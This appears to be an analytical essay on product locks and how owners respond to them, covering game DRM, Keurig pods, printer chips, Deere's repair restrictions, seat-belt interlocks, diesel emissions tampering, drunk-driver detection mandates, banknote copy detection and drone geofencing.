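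William Volckmann, a research associate at the University of North Carolina, studied 86 games protected by Denuvo and sold on the online shop Steam between 2014 and 2022. Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* reports his estimates that a game cracked in its first week lost about 20 percent of its revenue, while one cracked after six weeks lost about 5 percent. He estimated that the loss was close to zero if the protection lasted twelve weeks, because most games have earned nearly all their money by then.

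These estimates compare cracked games with games not yet cracked. The comparison is fair only if crackers do not choose their targets for reasons related to sales. Volckmann found that neither price nor user ratings predicted how quickly a game was cracked, according to heise online's *Games*. This supports the comparison, though a much-anticipated game might attract crackers for reasons not reflected in its ratings. He also had to infer sales from user reviews and player counts.

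A more basic limit is that every game in the sample had Denuvo. Players who refuse to buy any game with Denuvo are missing from both sides of the comparison, so the 20 percent is only the difference in earnings between games with an unbroken lock and games with a broken one. To estimate what a publisher would gain by adding the lock, one would have to subtract the sales lost to those players. Volckmann acknowledged that players generally dislike Denuvo, and concluded that publishers could remove it after about three months with minimal losses.

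By mid-2026, crackers had broken or bypassed every game that used Denuvo, according to Flores's *There Are No More Remaining Uncracked Denuvo Games*. Earlier games kept the revenue they earned while their protection held, but a new game benefits only if its protection survives the first few weeks.

The two studies can be reconciled because they cover products that sell differently. A new game sells mostly to people who already know they want it, and copy protection can protect those sales because some buyers would take a free copy if they could find one. An old jazz album sells slowly, to people who first have to hear it somewhere, and copy protection can prevent those sales by making the album harder to hear.

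Piracy was common. PC Gamer's *The state of PC piracy in 2016* roughly estimates that 30 to 35 percent of PC gamers pirated games, and cites a report of 2.4 billion illegal game downloads in 2014. But most of these people did not break a lock themselves, and wanting a free game is not the same as objecting to copy protection. The PC games market also grew from $18.6 billion in 2012 to $30 billion while protection became stricter, although free-to-play games account for some of that growth.

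### How a coffee pod, cartridge or spare part identifies itself

Vendor lock-in uses similar methods to control what an owner may attach to a machine. The simplest method is a mark that the machine recognises. Keurig's 2.0 coffee brewer, introduced in 2014, used an optical reader to check for a special ink on the lid of each pod and would not brew without it. Such a mark contains no secret, so anyone who can imitate it, or put a genuine one in front of the reader, can defeat the lock.

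Printer cartridges often carry a chip. In the stronger designs, the chip uses a secret key to prove to the printer that the cartridge is genuine, much as a payment card does to a bank. To make a compatible cartridge, a rival manufacturer must extract the key or find a flaw in the design.

Electronic parts in modern tractors may need "pairing", meaning that repair software must register a new part with the machine. A farmer can install a genuine replacement and still be unable to use it until someone with the right software arrives.

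### Keurig's brewer

Keurig's customers complained and bought fewer brewers. On Amazon, the 2.0 brewer averaged 2.5 stars out of 5, while an older, cheaper Keurig model had 4 stars and was the site's top-selling single-cup machine, Hartford Business Journal reported. Keurig sold 22 percent fewer brewers in early 2015 than a year before, according to Quartz's *Consumers really, really hated Keurig's attempt to monopolize coffee pods*. Sales of brewers and accessories fell by 23 percent over the 2015 financial year, Vermont Public (2015) reported.

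Keurig owners could easily bypass the coffee maker's reader with a piece of tape, and competing coffee companies gave away a gadget that did the same job, according to Boing Boing's *Keurig CEO blames disastrous financials on DRM* (2015).

Keurig had also withdrawn My K-Cup, a refillable filter that let people brew any ground coffee. Keurig's chief executive, Brian Kelley, told analysts that this was wrong and that the company had underestimated customers' passion for the filter. Keurig then brought it back. Fortune (2015) quotes Kelley as saying that customers should be able to brew "any brand of coffee in their machine".

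Keurig had other problems at the time, which accounts of consumers defeating the lock often leave out. It had recalled 7.2 million of its Mini Plus brewers, and *Keurigs Earnings Hit By Brewer Recall Q1 Sales Are Flat* (Jed, 2015) quotes the company blaming the recall for part of a weak holiday season. Fox Business' *Keurig Has a Brewer Problem That's Hurting K-Cup Sales* adds that consumers had begun to worry about the plastic waste and the cost per cup. Kelley attributed part of the slump to confusion about which pods would work. Facing unhappy investors, he may also have preferred to blame the lock because it was a decision he could reverse.

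People who already owned a brewer kept using it. Pod revenue held roughly steady over the year, and Keurig estimated that shops sold 7 percent more pods in the final quarter than a year earlier, according to VendingMarketWatch's *Keurig Green Mountain Reports Fourth Quarter And Fiscal Year 2015 Financial Results*. The lock probably hurt sales of the new machine, given the reviews and Kelley's admission, but nobody has separated its effect from that of other causes.

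### Printer cartridges in court

Printer makers have often sold printers cheaply and profited from ink and toner, which gives rivals a reason to sell compatible cartridges. Much of the resistance has therefore come from other companies, and American courts have decided some of the main disputes.

In *Lexmark v. Static Control Components* (2004), the printer maker Lexmark argued that a rival had broken the Digital Millennium Copyright Act by selling chips that made refilled toner cartridges look genuine. A federal appeals court lifted the order blocking those sales. It reasoned that the lock did not really control access to Lexmark's copyrighted program, because anyone who bought a printer could read the program from its memory. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the Supreme Court held that Lexmark could not use its patents to stop companies from refilling cartridges it had already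 sold.

Neither decision prohibited the chips. Lexmark lost some legal means of stopping those who got round them, but it could still make them harder to imitate. Manufacturers can also change a lock after the sale. In 2016 many HP printers began to reject rival cartridges that had previously worked, because HP had added a restriction in a software update. After complaints, HP apologised for explaining the change badly and offered an update that removed the restriction.

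Customers in the 2017 case also had a choice that buyers of locked products rarely get. Lexmark sold some toner cartridges at full price, and others at a discount to customers who agreed to use them once and return them. A chip on the discounted cartridges enforced the agreement. Customers who took the discount knew what they were giving up for it.

### Farm machinery and the case against Deere

Farmers had long repaired their own tractors. As the machines came to depend on software, John Deere gave only its authorised dealers the tools for some electronic repairs. Farmers then had to wait for a dealer and pay for the work, sometimes in the middle of a harvest. Some farmers hacked the software on their own equipment, according to an article quoted in *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (Tsai, 2026).

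Deere had promised in earlier voluntary agreements to supply parts and tools. According to 404 Media, these were often unavailable, overpriced or worse than what dealers had, and the agreements gave farmers few ways to enforce them.

Farmers sued Deere in 2022, and the company agreed to pay $99 million without admitting wrongdoing. Judge Iain Johnston gave the settlement preliminary approval on 18 May 2026. It covers farmers who paid Deere or its dealers for repairs to large equipment since January 2018, and they have until 31 December 2026 to claim, according to Victoria in *John Deere's $99 Million Repair Settlement Covers Owners Who Paid Deere Dealers*. The fund would return 26 to 53 percent of the alleged overcharges, which puts the alleged total at about $190 million to $380 million. Well over 200,000 farmers could claim, so the average payment would be under $500 if they all did.

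The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US agency that enforces competition law, brought its own case against Deere in January 2025 together with several states, alleging that the company had used its control of the software to monopolise repairs. On 8 July 2026 the FTC and five states announced a ten-year settlement. Deere must give farmers and independent repairers the same resources as its dealers, on fair and reasonable terms. These include software to read and clear fault codes, pair new parts, and restart a machine after an emissions-related shutdown. Deere must also share most future tools once more than half of its American dealers have them.

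The order will have the force of law only once a judge signs it, and the FTC still listed the case as pending in late July. Deere has agreed to comply in the meantime, according to the text published by the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. Nathan Proctor of the consumer group U.S. PIRG said the order was much better than the farmers' own settlement.

The case eventually drew support from both parties. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner, dissented when the Democratic majority sued, because he thought the lawsuit had disrupted settlement talks. He later backed the settlement as chairman, and the commission approved it 2–0. According to Mondaq's *Right To Repair*, the FTC's policy against unlawful repair restrictions, adopted unanimously in 2021, remains in effect.

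### Repair votes and repair laws

Voters have supported repair rights by wide margins. In 2020, about 75 percent of Massachusetts voters chose to give car owners and independent garages access to the data that newer cars transmit wirelessly. Maine passed a similar measure in 2023 with about 84 percent of the vote. These votes are better evidence of general opinion than online reviews, because people without a grievance also took part. But voting for repair rights costs voters nothing, so the results do not show that they would pay more for a repairable car.

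Legislatures have moved in the same direction. All fifty states have at least considered a repair law, according to Techdirt's *'Right To Repair' State Laws Continue To Surge, But Enforcement Remains Nonexistent* (2026). It lists eight states that have passed one but omits Connecticut and Kansas, so at least ten states have repair laws. *Right to Repair in 2026* (2026), by the Tech Care Association, a trade group for repair shops, describes the three newest laws.

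| State | Start | Main limits and duties |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | In effect since 1 September 2026 | Manufacturers have up to a year after a device's first sale in the state to supply parts, tools and manuals, and may require remote authorisation before a part works |
| Connecticut | In effect since 1 July 2026 | Repair shops without the manufacturer's authorisation must tell customers so in writing, and disclose used or unofficial parts |
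| Kansas | Enacted in 2026 | Covers only equipment made for sale in the state from 1 July 2027 |

Only the state attorney general can enforce any of these three laws. Enforcement has been weak elsewhere too. Techdirt's Karl Bode knew of no enforcement in any state until 2026, when Acme Revival, which connects customers with repair technicians, used Colorado's law to sue three manufacturers, including Toast, which makes payment terminals for restaurants.

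Repair laws also leave most locks in place. Under the Deere order, a new part still has to be paired with the tractor, but farmers can get the software that pairs it. Texas lets manufacturers keep remote control of pairing. People who bypass a software lock to repair a device may also need an exemption from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a federal copyright law. The US Copyright Office plans to recommend renewing the exemption for consumer devices.

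New York has gone further with cars. A law that takes effect in February 2027 bans subscriptions for certain features, such as heated seats, if the car already contains the hardware and the feature costs nothing to keep running. The state senate passed it by 57 votes to 3, according to UA.News' *Hochul signs law banning subscriptions for some car features in New York*. The law still allows subscriptions for many connected services and for software-based driver assistance.

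### Locked products that people bought anyway

Game consoles run only games that the manufacturer has approved, and Sony still sold more than 150 million of its PlayStation 2. For most of the iPhone's history, Apple has let ordinary users install apps only from its own store, and it sells more than 200 million iPhones a year. Netflix and Spotify deliver encrypted films and songs that stop playing when the paid subscription ends. At the end of 2024, Netflix had more than 300 million paying subscribers and Spotify had more than 260 million.

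How far these sales show acceptance depends on what else people could have bought. Nobody could buy an unlocked PlayStation, although a PC would play many games. iPhone buyers could have chosen Android phones, most of which allow apps from outside the official store, but those phones differ from iPhones in many other ways. Streaming is the clearest case of acceptance, because after 2009 the major labels sold downloads that customers could copy and keep, and millions of people still moved to a locked service that didn't let them keep the music.

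People who accepted these restrictions got a lot in return. For about the price of one album a month, a Spotify subscriber can play almost any well-known song on a phone or computer without managing files. Console makers often sell consoles at little or no profit and make their money from games, so buyers get cheaper hardware. Locking the console also makes it harder to cheat in online games. Apple checks apps before offering them, which protects some owners from malicious software, although Apple also collects a commission on many sales.

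The buyer of a Keurig 2.0 got less in return for the lock. Older Keurig machines had let her use her own coffee, and the new one cost more. Farmers likewise could no longer do repairs that they or their parents had done for decades. Sony also removed the PlayStation 3's option to run Linux in a 2010 update, and Netflix began to stop households from sharing passwords with each other in 2023. But most people had bought a console to play games and a subscription to watch films or hear music, and the locks seldom interfered with that.

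### Most users or a vocal minority?

The most active opponents were often businesses. Rival coffee companies distributed the gadget that defeated Keurig's reader, and cartridge makers and refillers fought Lexmark in court. The repair movement started as a niche campaign by independent car mechanics who wanted access to diagnostic software (Kramer, Lechner and White, 2026, *Right-To-Repair Laws Create Manufacturer Compliance Maze*). These businesses had more money at stake than a typical owner, who might lose a few dollars on a cartridge.

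The opposition still reflected wider public opinion. The votes in Massachusetts and Maine show that most people side with the mechanics when someone else has organised the campaign. But people who agree with the mechanics may still buy an iPhone and never think about its app store.

Use of Deere's own repair software is another indication, though an ambiguous one. The company launched a version for owners, Pro Service, which connects to a machine and diagnoses faults. After a year it had about a thousand daily users, according to a Wired report that Tsai quotes. That figure is hard to compare with the 200,000 farmers in the class action, because tractors do not break down every day. If a typical user opened the software on five days a year, a thousand daily users would mean about 73,000 people over the year. If the users were mostly repair shops that opened it every working day, the total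 might be little more than a thousand. Many farmers had never heard of the service, so low use does not show that they were happy to rely on the dealer.

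## What happened when vehicles restrained their owners for safety or clean air?

Copy protection and repair locks mostly made money for the companies that installed them, but American regulators have also required restrictions in cars, trucks and tractors to save lives or keep the air clean. Many owners disabled these restrictions, which suggests that owners don't resent only the locks that enrich a vendor. Congress soon repealed one of the requirements, and since 2025 the federal government has been loosening enforcement of another.

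### The seat-belt interlock

An interlock keeps a machine from working until its user takes a required step. In the early 1970s few Americans wore seat belts, and the federal road-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wanted equipment, chiefly air bags, that would protect them without any effort on their part. From January 1972 carmakers had to install either such equipment or a light and buzzer that went on for at least a minute if someone drove off unbelted. Nearly all chose the buzzer, which drivers easily defeated. *Buckling Up* (2004), a review by the Transportation Research Board of the US National Academies, reports that NHTSA turned to the interlock as a stopgap when air bags fell behind schedule.

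The rule took effect on 15 August 1973 and covered cars of model year 1974. Sensors detected whether each front seat was occupied and whether its belt was latched or at least pulled out from its stowed position. The starter worked only if each front-seat occupant sat down first and then used the belt, so a belt fastened beforehand did not count. If someone unbuckled during the trip, an alarm sounded, but the engine kept running.

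The system also bothered people who always wore their belts. A driver could not let the engine idle or move the car a few metres without buckling up. According to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*, the sensor in the passenger seat sometimes registered luggage or a bag of groceries as a passenger and kept the car from starting. Cars had an emergency button for such cases, but it sometimes failed too. Carmakers had only about six months' notice to build the system.

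### How many drivers buckled up, and for how long?

NHTSA had done little testing beforehand. The Transportation Research Board found only one agency-funded study, a 1973 comparison of rental cars by Cohen and Brown. Drivers without any system used their belts on 23 percent of trips. Two versions of the buzzer raised this to 51 and 49 percent, and the interlock raised it to 56 percent, which was not significantly better than the buzzers. A third of the drivers in each equipped group said they would disconnect the system in their own car, and drivers were more likely to say so when the system was more demanding.

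After cars with the interlock went on sale, the researcher Leon Robertson counted belted drivers at 138 roadside sites in six metropolitan areas. NHTSA later did its own count in 19 cities.

| Share of drivers using belts | No system | Buzzer and light | Interlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental-car trial, 1973 | 23% | 49–51% | 56% |
| Robertson's roadside counts | 23% (1972 cars) | 25% (1972 cars), 28% (1973 cars) | 59% (1974 cars) |
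| NHTSA's 19 cities | not counted | 28% (1973 cars) | 67% (1974 cars) |

The buzzer raised belt use in rental cars but had almost no effect in ordinary cars, whereas the interlock did about equally well in both. The buzzer probably did better in rental cars because people seldom bother to disable a device in a car they will return in a few days. The rental trial was therefore a poor guide to how owners would treat either device. In that trial the buzzer did nearly as well as the interlock, but in ordinary cars the interlock at first roughly doubled belt use.

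Some of that increase may have come from more convenient belts. In the rental trial, the cars with interlocks had a shoulder belt that stayed attached to the lap belt and locked only when the car stopped suddenly. Robertson found that 48 percent of drivers in 1974 cars wore both belts, compared with 7 percent in 1973 cars, and convenience could explain part of that difference.

The gains did not last, because many owners disconnected or bypassed the interlock. In 1977 NHTSA observed about 54,000 drivers at traffic lights in 11 cities. Automotive Fleet's *Seat Belt Usage Down* (1977) reports that only 29.2 percent of those in 1974 models wore a belt. The earlier count covered different cities, and belt use had also fallen generally, so disconnected interlocks did not cause the whole drop from 67 percent. But belt use was higher in 1974 cars than in 1977 cars, where only 19.8 percent of drivers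 wore one. Either some interlocks still worked or some people had kept the habit. NHTSA also blamed carmakers for making the belts in newer models less comfortable.

### Why Congress repealed it

In 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring interlocks or continuous buzzers, and allowed drivers and dealers to remove the interlocks already in cars. Much of the disconnecting that followed was therefore legal.

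NHTSA replaced the interlock with a light and chime that lasted four to eight seconds. It then tested this reminder on rental cars at Phoenix airport, where 13.1 percent of drivers wore both belts, compared with 12.8 percent in cars with no reminder. The Transportation Research Board found no empirical basis for the eight-second limit, which was still in force 30 years later.

Nobody profited from the interlock as Keurig hoped to profit from coffee pods, and it usually protected the same person it annoyed. It fits Gilmore's forecast awkwardly because it protected the owner from her own choice, which Schoen would have called paternalist. Its designers also treated her as the adversary, choosing the sequence of checks to stop the tricks that had defeated the buzzer.

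Drivers seem to have rejected the interlock partly because they did not think it protected them. In a 1978 national survey, many people who did not wear belts said that belts were dangerous. But many people who believed in the benefit still did not wear belts. A study that carmakers commissioned in the mid-1980s found that 86 percent of Americans believed seat belts saved lives and only 41 percent wore them, according to Marist Poll's *Time Machine*.

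### Belt laws and a milder interlock

The 1978 survey also found that Americans preferred automatic crash protection by two to one over any policy that forced them to buckle up. The question grouped interlocks with fines for not wearing a belt, yet of the two, only belt laws survived.

In 1984 the US transportation secretary ordered automatic protection in new cars but said the requirement might lapse if enough states made seat belts compulsory by 1989. This gave carmakers a strong interest in state belt laws, and they paid for a large lobbying campaign. Too few states passed them in time, but by 1992 such laws covered 93 percent of the population. Belt use among drivers rose from 11 percent in 1980 to 49 percent in 1990, and a 2025 survey found that 91.3 percent of adults in front seats wore belts.

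Enforcement probably accounts for part of the rise in belt use. In the early 2000s, belt use averaged 80 percent in states where police could stop a driver just for being unbelted, and 69 percent in states where police needed another reason for the stop or where no belt law covered adults. These states also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of policing. But fines have a practical advantage over interlocks, because they don't prevent an unbelted driver from moving her car down the driveway or leave a belted driver stranded when a sensor fails.

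In 2012 Congress allowed carmakers to use seat belt interlocks to meet federal safety rules, but did not require them to. General Motors then offered fleets a gentler version that let the engine start but locked the gearshift for up to 30 seconds if someone in front was unbelted. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, tried it on volunteers in Maryland, including 32 who had recently received a ticket for not wearing a belt and admitted that they sometimes went without.

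The part-time seat belt users all drove a car with a persistent reminder for a week. In the second week, half of them switched to the gearshift interlock and wore their belts for 89 percent of their travel time, up from 85 percent. Belt use among those who kept the reminder fell from 77 to 69 percent. Six of the 16 people with the interlock bypassed it at least once. The interlock also initially blocked all of another 16 volunteers who said they always buckled up, because they were used to shifting into gear before putting on their belts.

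About 80 percent of all participants still called a gearshift interlock acceptable, according to The Day. Only 32 percent favoured an ignition interlock like the one from 1974, while more than 80 percent favoured reminders. The participants were a small group of volunteers, not a representative sample of American drivers. People who call an interlock acceptable after a week in a borrowed car also might not buy one or leave it connected for years. But the same people gave much more support to the interlock that interrupted them less, although both types protect the same person from the same danger.

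### How diesel emissions controls work

Diesel emissions controls mostly benefit people outside the vehicle. Diesel engines produce soot and nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs and heart. A particulate filter in the exhaust traps the soot. To reduce nitrogen oxides, most diesel trucks built since 2010 and many tractors inject diesel exhaust fluid into the exhaust. The fluid reacts with the nitrogen oxides over a catalyst and turns most of them into harmless nitrogen and water.

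The owner pays for the fluid and for repairs, but an engine can run well without either control. Manufacturers therefore programmed trucks to lose power if the fluid ran out or the system failed. Engineers call this loss of power an inducement because it is meant to make the driver refill the tank or get a repair. Before August 2025, an inducement could limit a truck to five miles an hour within hours of a fault, according to *Administrator Zeldin Takes Additional Measures to Address Diesel Exhaust Fluid (DEF) Issues* (2026) from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which sets and enforces federal pollution limits.

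The Clean Air Act forbids anyone to remove these emission controls or sell products that defeat them, but many owners of diesel pickups bought such products.

### How many pickups lost their controls?

In *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020), the EPA's enforcement staff estimated that 557,478 larger diesel pickups had lost all their emissions controls between 2009 and 2019. That was about 15 percent of the roughly 3.8 million such trucks that manufacturers had certified with controls and that were still registered in 2016.

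The staff worked from sales records obtained while investigating companies that made or sold defeat products. They counted each product as one stripped truck, because sellers usually tie a product to a single vehicle. The records directly supported 352,109 trucks, or 9 percent of the fleet. The staff extrapolated the other 205,369. When the records came from distributors rather than the manufacturer, the staff assumed that these distributors accounted for 25, 50 or 75 percent of the product's total sales, depending on how many other shops offered it. At 50 percent, for example, they counted a thousand recorded sales as two thousand trucks.

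The count covers only the tampering that EPA investigators had come across, and the EPA said it was not an estimate of how common tampering is. It leaves out companies the agency never investigated, 12 product lines for which it had no sales data, and trucks that had lost only some of their controls. On the other hand, the distributors' shares were guesses, and some buyers may never have installed what they bought. The EPA also compared eleven years of tampering with the trucks registered in a single year.

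Seth Gerhart of the EPA's internal watchdog said "no one really knows" how widespread tampering was (EPA Office of Inspector General's *Report Overview with Seth Gerhart*). He added that the rate could be as high as 40 percent of all diesel trucks, counting partial tampering and sellers the EPA had not found. That was one staff member's estimate, so it deserves much less weight than the sales records.

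A minority of trucks with their emissions controls removed can cancel most of the public benefit. In tests, pickups without controls emitted 30 to 300 times as much nitrogen oxide as intact ones. The EPA calculated that the 557,478 stripped trucks would pollute as much over their lifetimes as 9.7 million additional trucks with working controls, or about two and a half times the whole certified fleet. Compliance by 85 percent of owners would therefore have delivered far less than 85 percent of the reduction.

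### Why owners removed them

According to the EPA, some owners tampered with emissions controls to avoid the cost and time of maintenance, while others wanted more power, better fuel economy or a customised truck. Farmers and truckers complained above all about breakdowns, because a failed sensor could stop a truck on the road or a tractor during harvest.

Troy Lake, who owned a repair shop in Colorado, became the best-known defender of this view. He served seven months in prison after his employees disabled the diagnostic systems on 344 heavy vehicles, including school buses and fire trucks. Lake said he altered the vehicles so they would work reliably in harsh winters, and President Trump pardoned him in late 2025, according to Fleet Maintenance's *DOJ won't pursue jail time for diesel deleting* (2026).

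The EPA's state figures only partly support this explanation. Some cold states had the highest shares of pickups whose emissions controls had been removed, with 25.6 percent in North Dakota and 24.4 percent in Idaho. But Alabama, at 19.0 percent, was slightly ahead of Alaska, at 18.0 percent, and Florida was close to Minnesota. About half of the trucks were no more than three years old when the controls were removed, so worn-out parts cannot have been the main reason, though new systems can also fail.

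Removing an emissions control was not always cheaper than replacing it. Steve Hoke, who runs a diesel emissions repair business, said he had heard of owners who spent $5,000 to eliminate a component they could have replaced for $1,200. Some may have expected the new part to fail too. Others probably cared more about how the truck drove, or got bad advice.

Evidence that the breakdowns were a real problem came in March 2026, when, according to the EPA's timeline, the agency told manufacturers that they could stop inaccurate failure warnings by replacing the sensors that check the fluid's quality. It cited preliminary findings from warranty and failure data that it had demanded from the 14 largest manufacturers. Some owners had evidently lost power even though their fluid was fine. An owner who supports clean air could reasonably resent that, but false alarms cannot explain why others removed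 their trucks' emissions controls for extra horsepower.

### What the government loosened

The first change came in August 2025, when the EPA issued guidance asking manufacturers to update the software in existing machines to address the forced loss of power.

| Machine | Before August 2025 | Under the new guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy trucks | As little as 5 mph within hours of a fault | A warning light for 650 miles or 10 hours, then a mild loss of power with no speed limit for up to 4,200 miles or two working weeks, and 25 mph after about four working weeks |
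| Farm equipment | The machine went idle after 4 hours | No effect for 36 hours, then a slight loss of torque, with up to 100 hours to find and fix the fault |

By July 2026 manufacturers had made the new software available for more than a million engines. The change was moderate. A driver who ignored the fault still ended up with a truck that was unusable on a motorway, but she now had time to finish the trip and book a repair first.

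On 21 January 2026 the Justice Department went further and announced that it would no longer bring criminal charges for tampering with vehicles' diagnostic systems. The National Agricultural Law Center traces the decision to an argument a repair-shop owner made while appealing her conviction. The Clean Air Act makes it a crime to tamper with a required "monitoring device", and she argued that a truck's diagnostic system is not one because it monitors the pollution controls rather than the pollution itself. No appeals court had ruled on this, and a future administration could start prosecuting again.

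Tampering remained illegal, and companies still risked large civil penalties. Two weeks before the announcement, the parts distributor Meyer agreed to pay $7.4 million over the sale of more than 90,000 defeat devices. But Fleet Maintenance doubted that the administration would pursue individuals, because the EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, had said that stopping these devices was not a priority. The EPA cannot stop an individual from driving a truck already stripped of its emissions controls. States may be able to, but some lack the necessary laws.

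The EPA also removed an obstacle to legitimate repairs. John Deere, whose repair locks farmers were fighting in court, had asked the agency whether customers and independent mechanics could override emissions controls during repairs. Some manufacturers had read the Clean Air Act as forbidding this. In guidance announced in February 2026, the EPA said that anyone may temporarily disable the controls for a repair, as long as the controls work again afterwards. The EPA's *Freedom to Fix* describes a further notice from July reminding car and truck makers that they must give independent shops the information and tools to repair emissions systems. Making repairs easier does not excuse tampering, and it gives owners who can fix a broken control themselves one less reason to remove it.

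Also in July, the EPA proposed to abolish the forced loss of power for new highway engines and new farm and construction machines, and to rely on visible or audible alerts instead. The numerical limits on pollution would stay the same (Guillén and Anchondo, 2026, *EPA taps brakes on Biden-era truck pollution rule*). A truck would still have to meet the limit when it left the factory, but nothing in the truck would compel its owner to keep buying the fluid. Congress similarly replaced the interlock with a chime in 1974, and the chime had no measurable effect. Truckers do face civil penalties for tampering, which unbelted drivers in the 1970s did not, but an inspector would first have to catch them.

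Environmental groups strongly opposed the plan. In *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and seven other organisations called power loss the primary means of ensuring compliance. They calculated that if 2 percent of heavy vehicles ran without the fluid, these vehicles' total nitrogen oxide emissions between 2027 and 2055 could rise by as much as 38 percent. If 20 percent did, the increase could reach 372 percent. The 2 and 20 percent figures are assumptions, not forecasts of what drivers would do. The groups fairly complained that the EPA had not tried to measure the effect itself. According to Clark's *What fleets need to know about EPA's proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* (2026), fleets were still waiting for the final rule in mid-November 2026.

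### Cars that would stop a drunk driver

In 2021, Congress returned to the idea of cars that block their owners from driving. That year's infrastructure law directs NHTSA to require technology in all new passenger cars that detects a drunk or impaired driver and then prevents or limits driving. Crashes involving a drunk driver killed 12,429 people in the United States in 2023, about 30 percent of all road deaths.

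The law requires the detection to be passive, so the driver should not have to do anything. Possible methods include sensors that sample the air in the car, a touch sensor that measures alcohol through the skin, and cameras that watch the driver's eyes and head. Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) insists in its *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026) that this is not an ignition interlock, by which it means the breath-testing device that courts order for convicted drunk drivers. But a car that will not move until its sensors indicate that the driver is sober still has an interlock in the ordinary sense, and it would apply to everybody, including people who have never driven drunk.

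NHTSA was supposed to issue the rule by November 2024, though the law allows up to three more years. In its February 2026 report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*, the agency said it knew of no product on the market that could detect impaired drivers accurately and passively. It gave no date for a rule.

The main technical problem is that drivers are sober on nearly all trips. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year. NHTSA warned that even a system with 99.9 percent accuracy could make millions to tens of millions of mistakes annually, counting both sober drivers it stopped and drunk ones it missed. If every car had the system and it misjudged one sober trip in a thousand, the total would be higher, at about 227 million wrongful interventions a year. A federal estimate puts drunk-driving episodes at 127 million in 2020, so even if the system caught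 every one, most of its interventions would stop sober drivers.

The carmakers' trade association similarly told regulators that an error on one trip in 10,000 could stop thousands of sober drivers every day. Based on NHTSA's number of trips, the total would eventually be about 62,000 a day. A brief delay might be tolerable, but a driver whose car would not start in a remote place at night would be in danger. Stopping a moving car is harder still, because a car that halts in its lane can cause a crash.

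The political argument has mostly been about whether the government could control people's cars. Opponents call the technology a "kill switch", and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, said it would give the government that control. Chris Swonger, who heads the main trade group for American distillers, replied that there would be no switch, no government control and no data sharing. The text of the law partly supports him, since it describes a system inside the car and doesn't mention remote control. But NHTSA still has to settle privacy and cybersecurity questions, so nobody can yet say what data the finished systems would keep or who could access them.

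Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, raised a better objection, that the dashboard could act as your "judge, your jury, and your executioner" even with no official involved. He imagined a mother whose car shuts down because she swerved in a snowstorm to avoid a neighbour's pet. He was worried about mistakes and the lack of any appeal, and the error rates show that this is a serious concern.

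In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against Massie's attempt to defund the programme, according to The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers*. Calling the device a "kill switch" had not won over a majority, but members were voting on something none of their constituents had yet encountered, whereas the Congress of 1974 was hearing from people whose cars would not start. In July Representative Scott Perry introduced the No Kill Switches in Cars Act, which would repeal the mandate. McGreevy (2026), in *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'*, reports that Perry cited privacy and cost.

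By then, many social media posts were claiming that cars would get a "kill switch" in 2027, and Consumer Reports published *No, Your Car Isn't Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* to correct them. In late October, Fix (2026) noted in *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* that NHTSA had still not issued any regulations.

Some buyers may get the technology before any mandate takes effect. IIHS plans to add features to prevent impaired driving and other risky behaviour to the criteria for its top safety award by 2030, and NHTSA is considering including them in the safety information it gives car buyers. Carmakers would then have a reason to offer such systems, and sales could show whether people want them voluntarily.

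## What happened when machines were built to refuse particular jobs?

The seat-belt interlock kept the car from starting until everyone in front had buckled up. Other machines do almost any job and block only particular ones. They have to check each job against a rule, and the check can be wrong.

A false refusal is a refusal of a lawful job. Sometimes the machine mistakes a harmless object for a forbidden one. Other times it recognises the object correctly but cannot verify that this owner is allowed to have it. AI chips that check a program before running it could make both kinds of mistake.

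### Banknotes in copiers and image software

Colour copiers, and later home scanners and printers, made it easier to counterfeit money. The central banks of the G10, a group of rich countries, began studying the problem in the early 1990s, and in May 2000 their governors authorised a system to deter people from using personal computers to counterfeit money. According to *About CBCDG*, the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, which runs the system, now has 36 members, all central banks or note-printing authorities.

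The system came into use in 2004. It relies on a digital watermark, a pattern hidden in the banknote's artwork that software can detect. When someone tries to reproduce a protected note, the equipment stops the job and alerts the user. Currency News reports that the watermark comes from the company Digimarc, whose contract with the central banks runs to the end of 2029.

The rule against copying banknotes is built into the equipment or the image software. The central banks decide which notes carry the mark that the software detects, and they gave manufacturers the detection software as a sealed component that they could not inspect. Neither the manufacturers nor the owner can easily add an exception. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group says that leading hardware and software companies adopted the system voluntarily.

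In early 2004, many users of Adobe's image editor Photoshop discovered by accident that the new version would not open scans of some banknotes. Adobe then confirmed that it had added the check. Some artists and designers complained that this would obstruct lawful work. Their complaint was reasonable, because American law allows one-sided colour pictures of banknotes that are much smaller or larger than the real thing, and the software cannot detect how a designer plans to use a picture.

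There are no good public figures on false refusals, but the system probably rarely mistakes an ordinary picture for money, because it looks for a watermark that is designed to be detected and that ordinary pictures do not contain. Most of the lawful jobs it blocks therefore involve real pictures of money. Few people ever need to copy these, so an accountant can use an office copier for her whole career without learning that it has the rule.

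It also helps that the owner may benefit from the check. Nobody reimburses a person or business that accepts a fake note, according to the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so a shopkeeper who owns a copier has reason to want the check. The group also says that the system does not track users and that independent testers confirmed this, but outsiders cannot easily verify that claim while the software stays secret.

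The check has been in ordinary office equipment for more than twenty years. Many owners do not know about it, and owners have not organised to remove it.

### Drones and no-fly zones

DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, built drones that would not fly into restricted areas, whatever the pilot's purpose. The drone compared its satellite position with a map of these areas, whose boundaries engineers call geofences. Videomaker's *DJI removes geofencing No Fly Zones* lists airports, power plants and government buildings among the restricted areas, along with temporary restrictions around emergencies such as wildfires.

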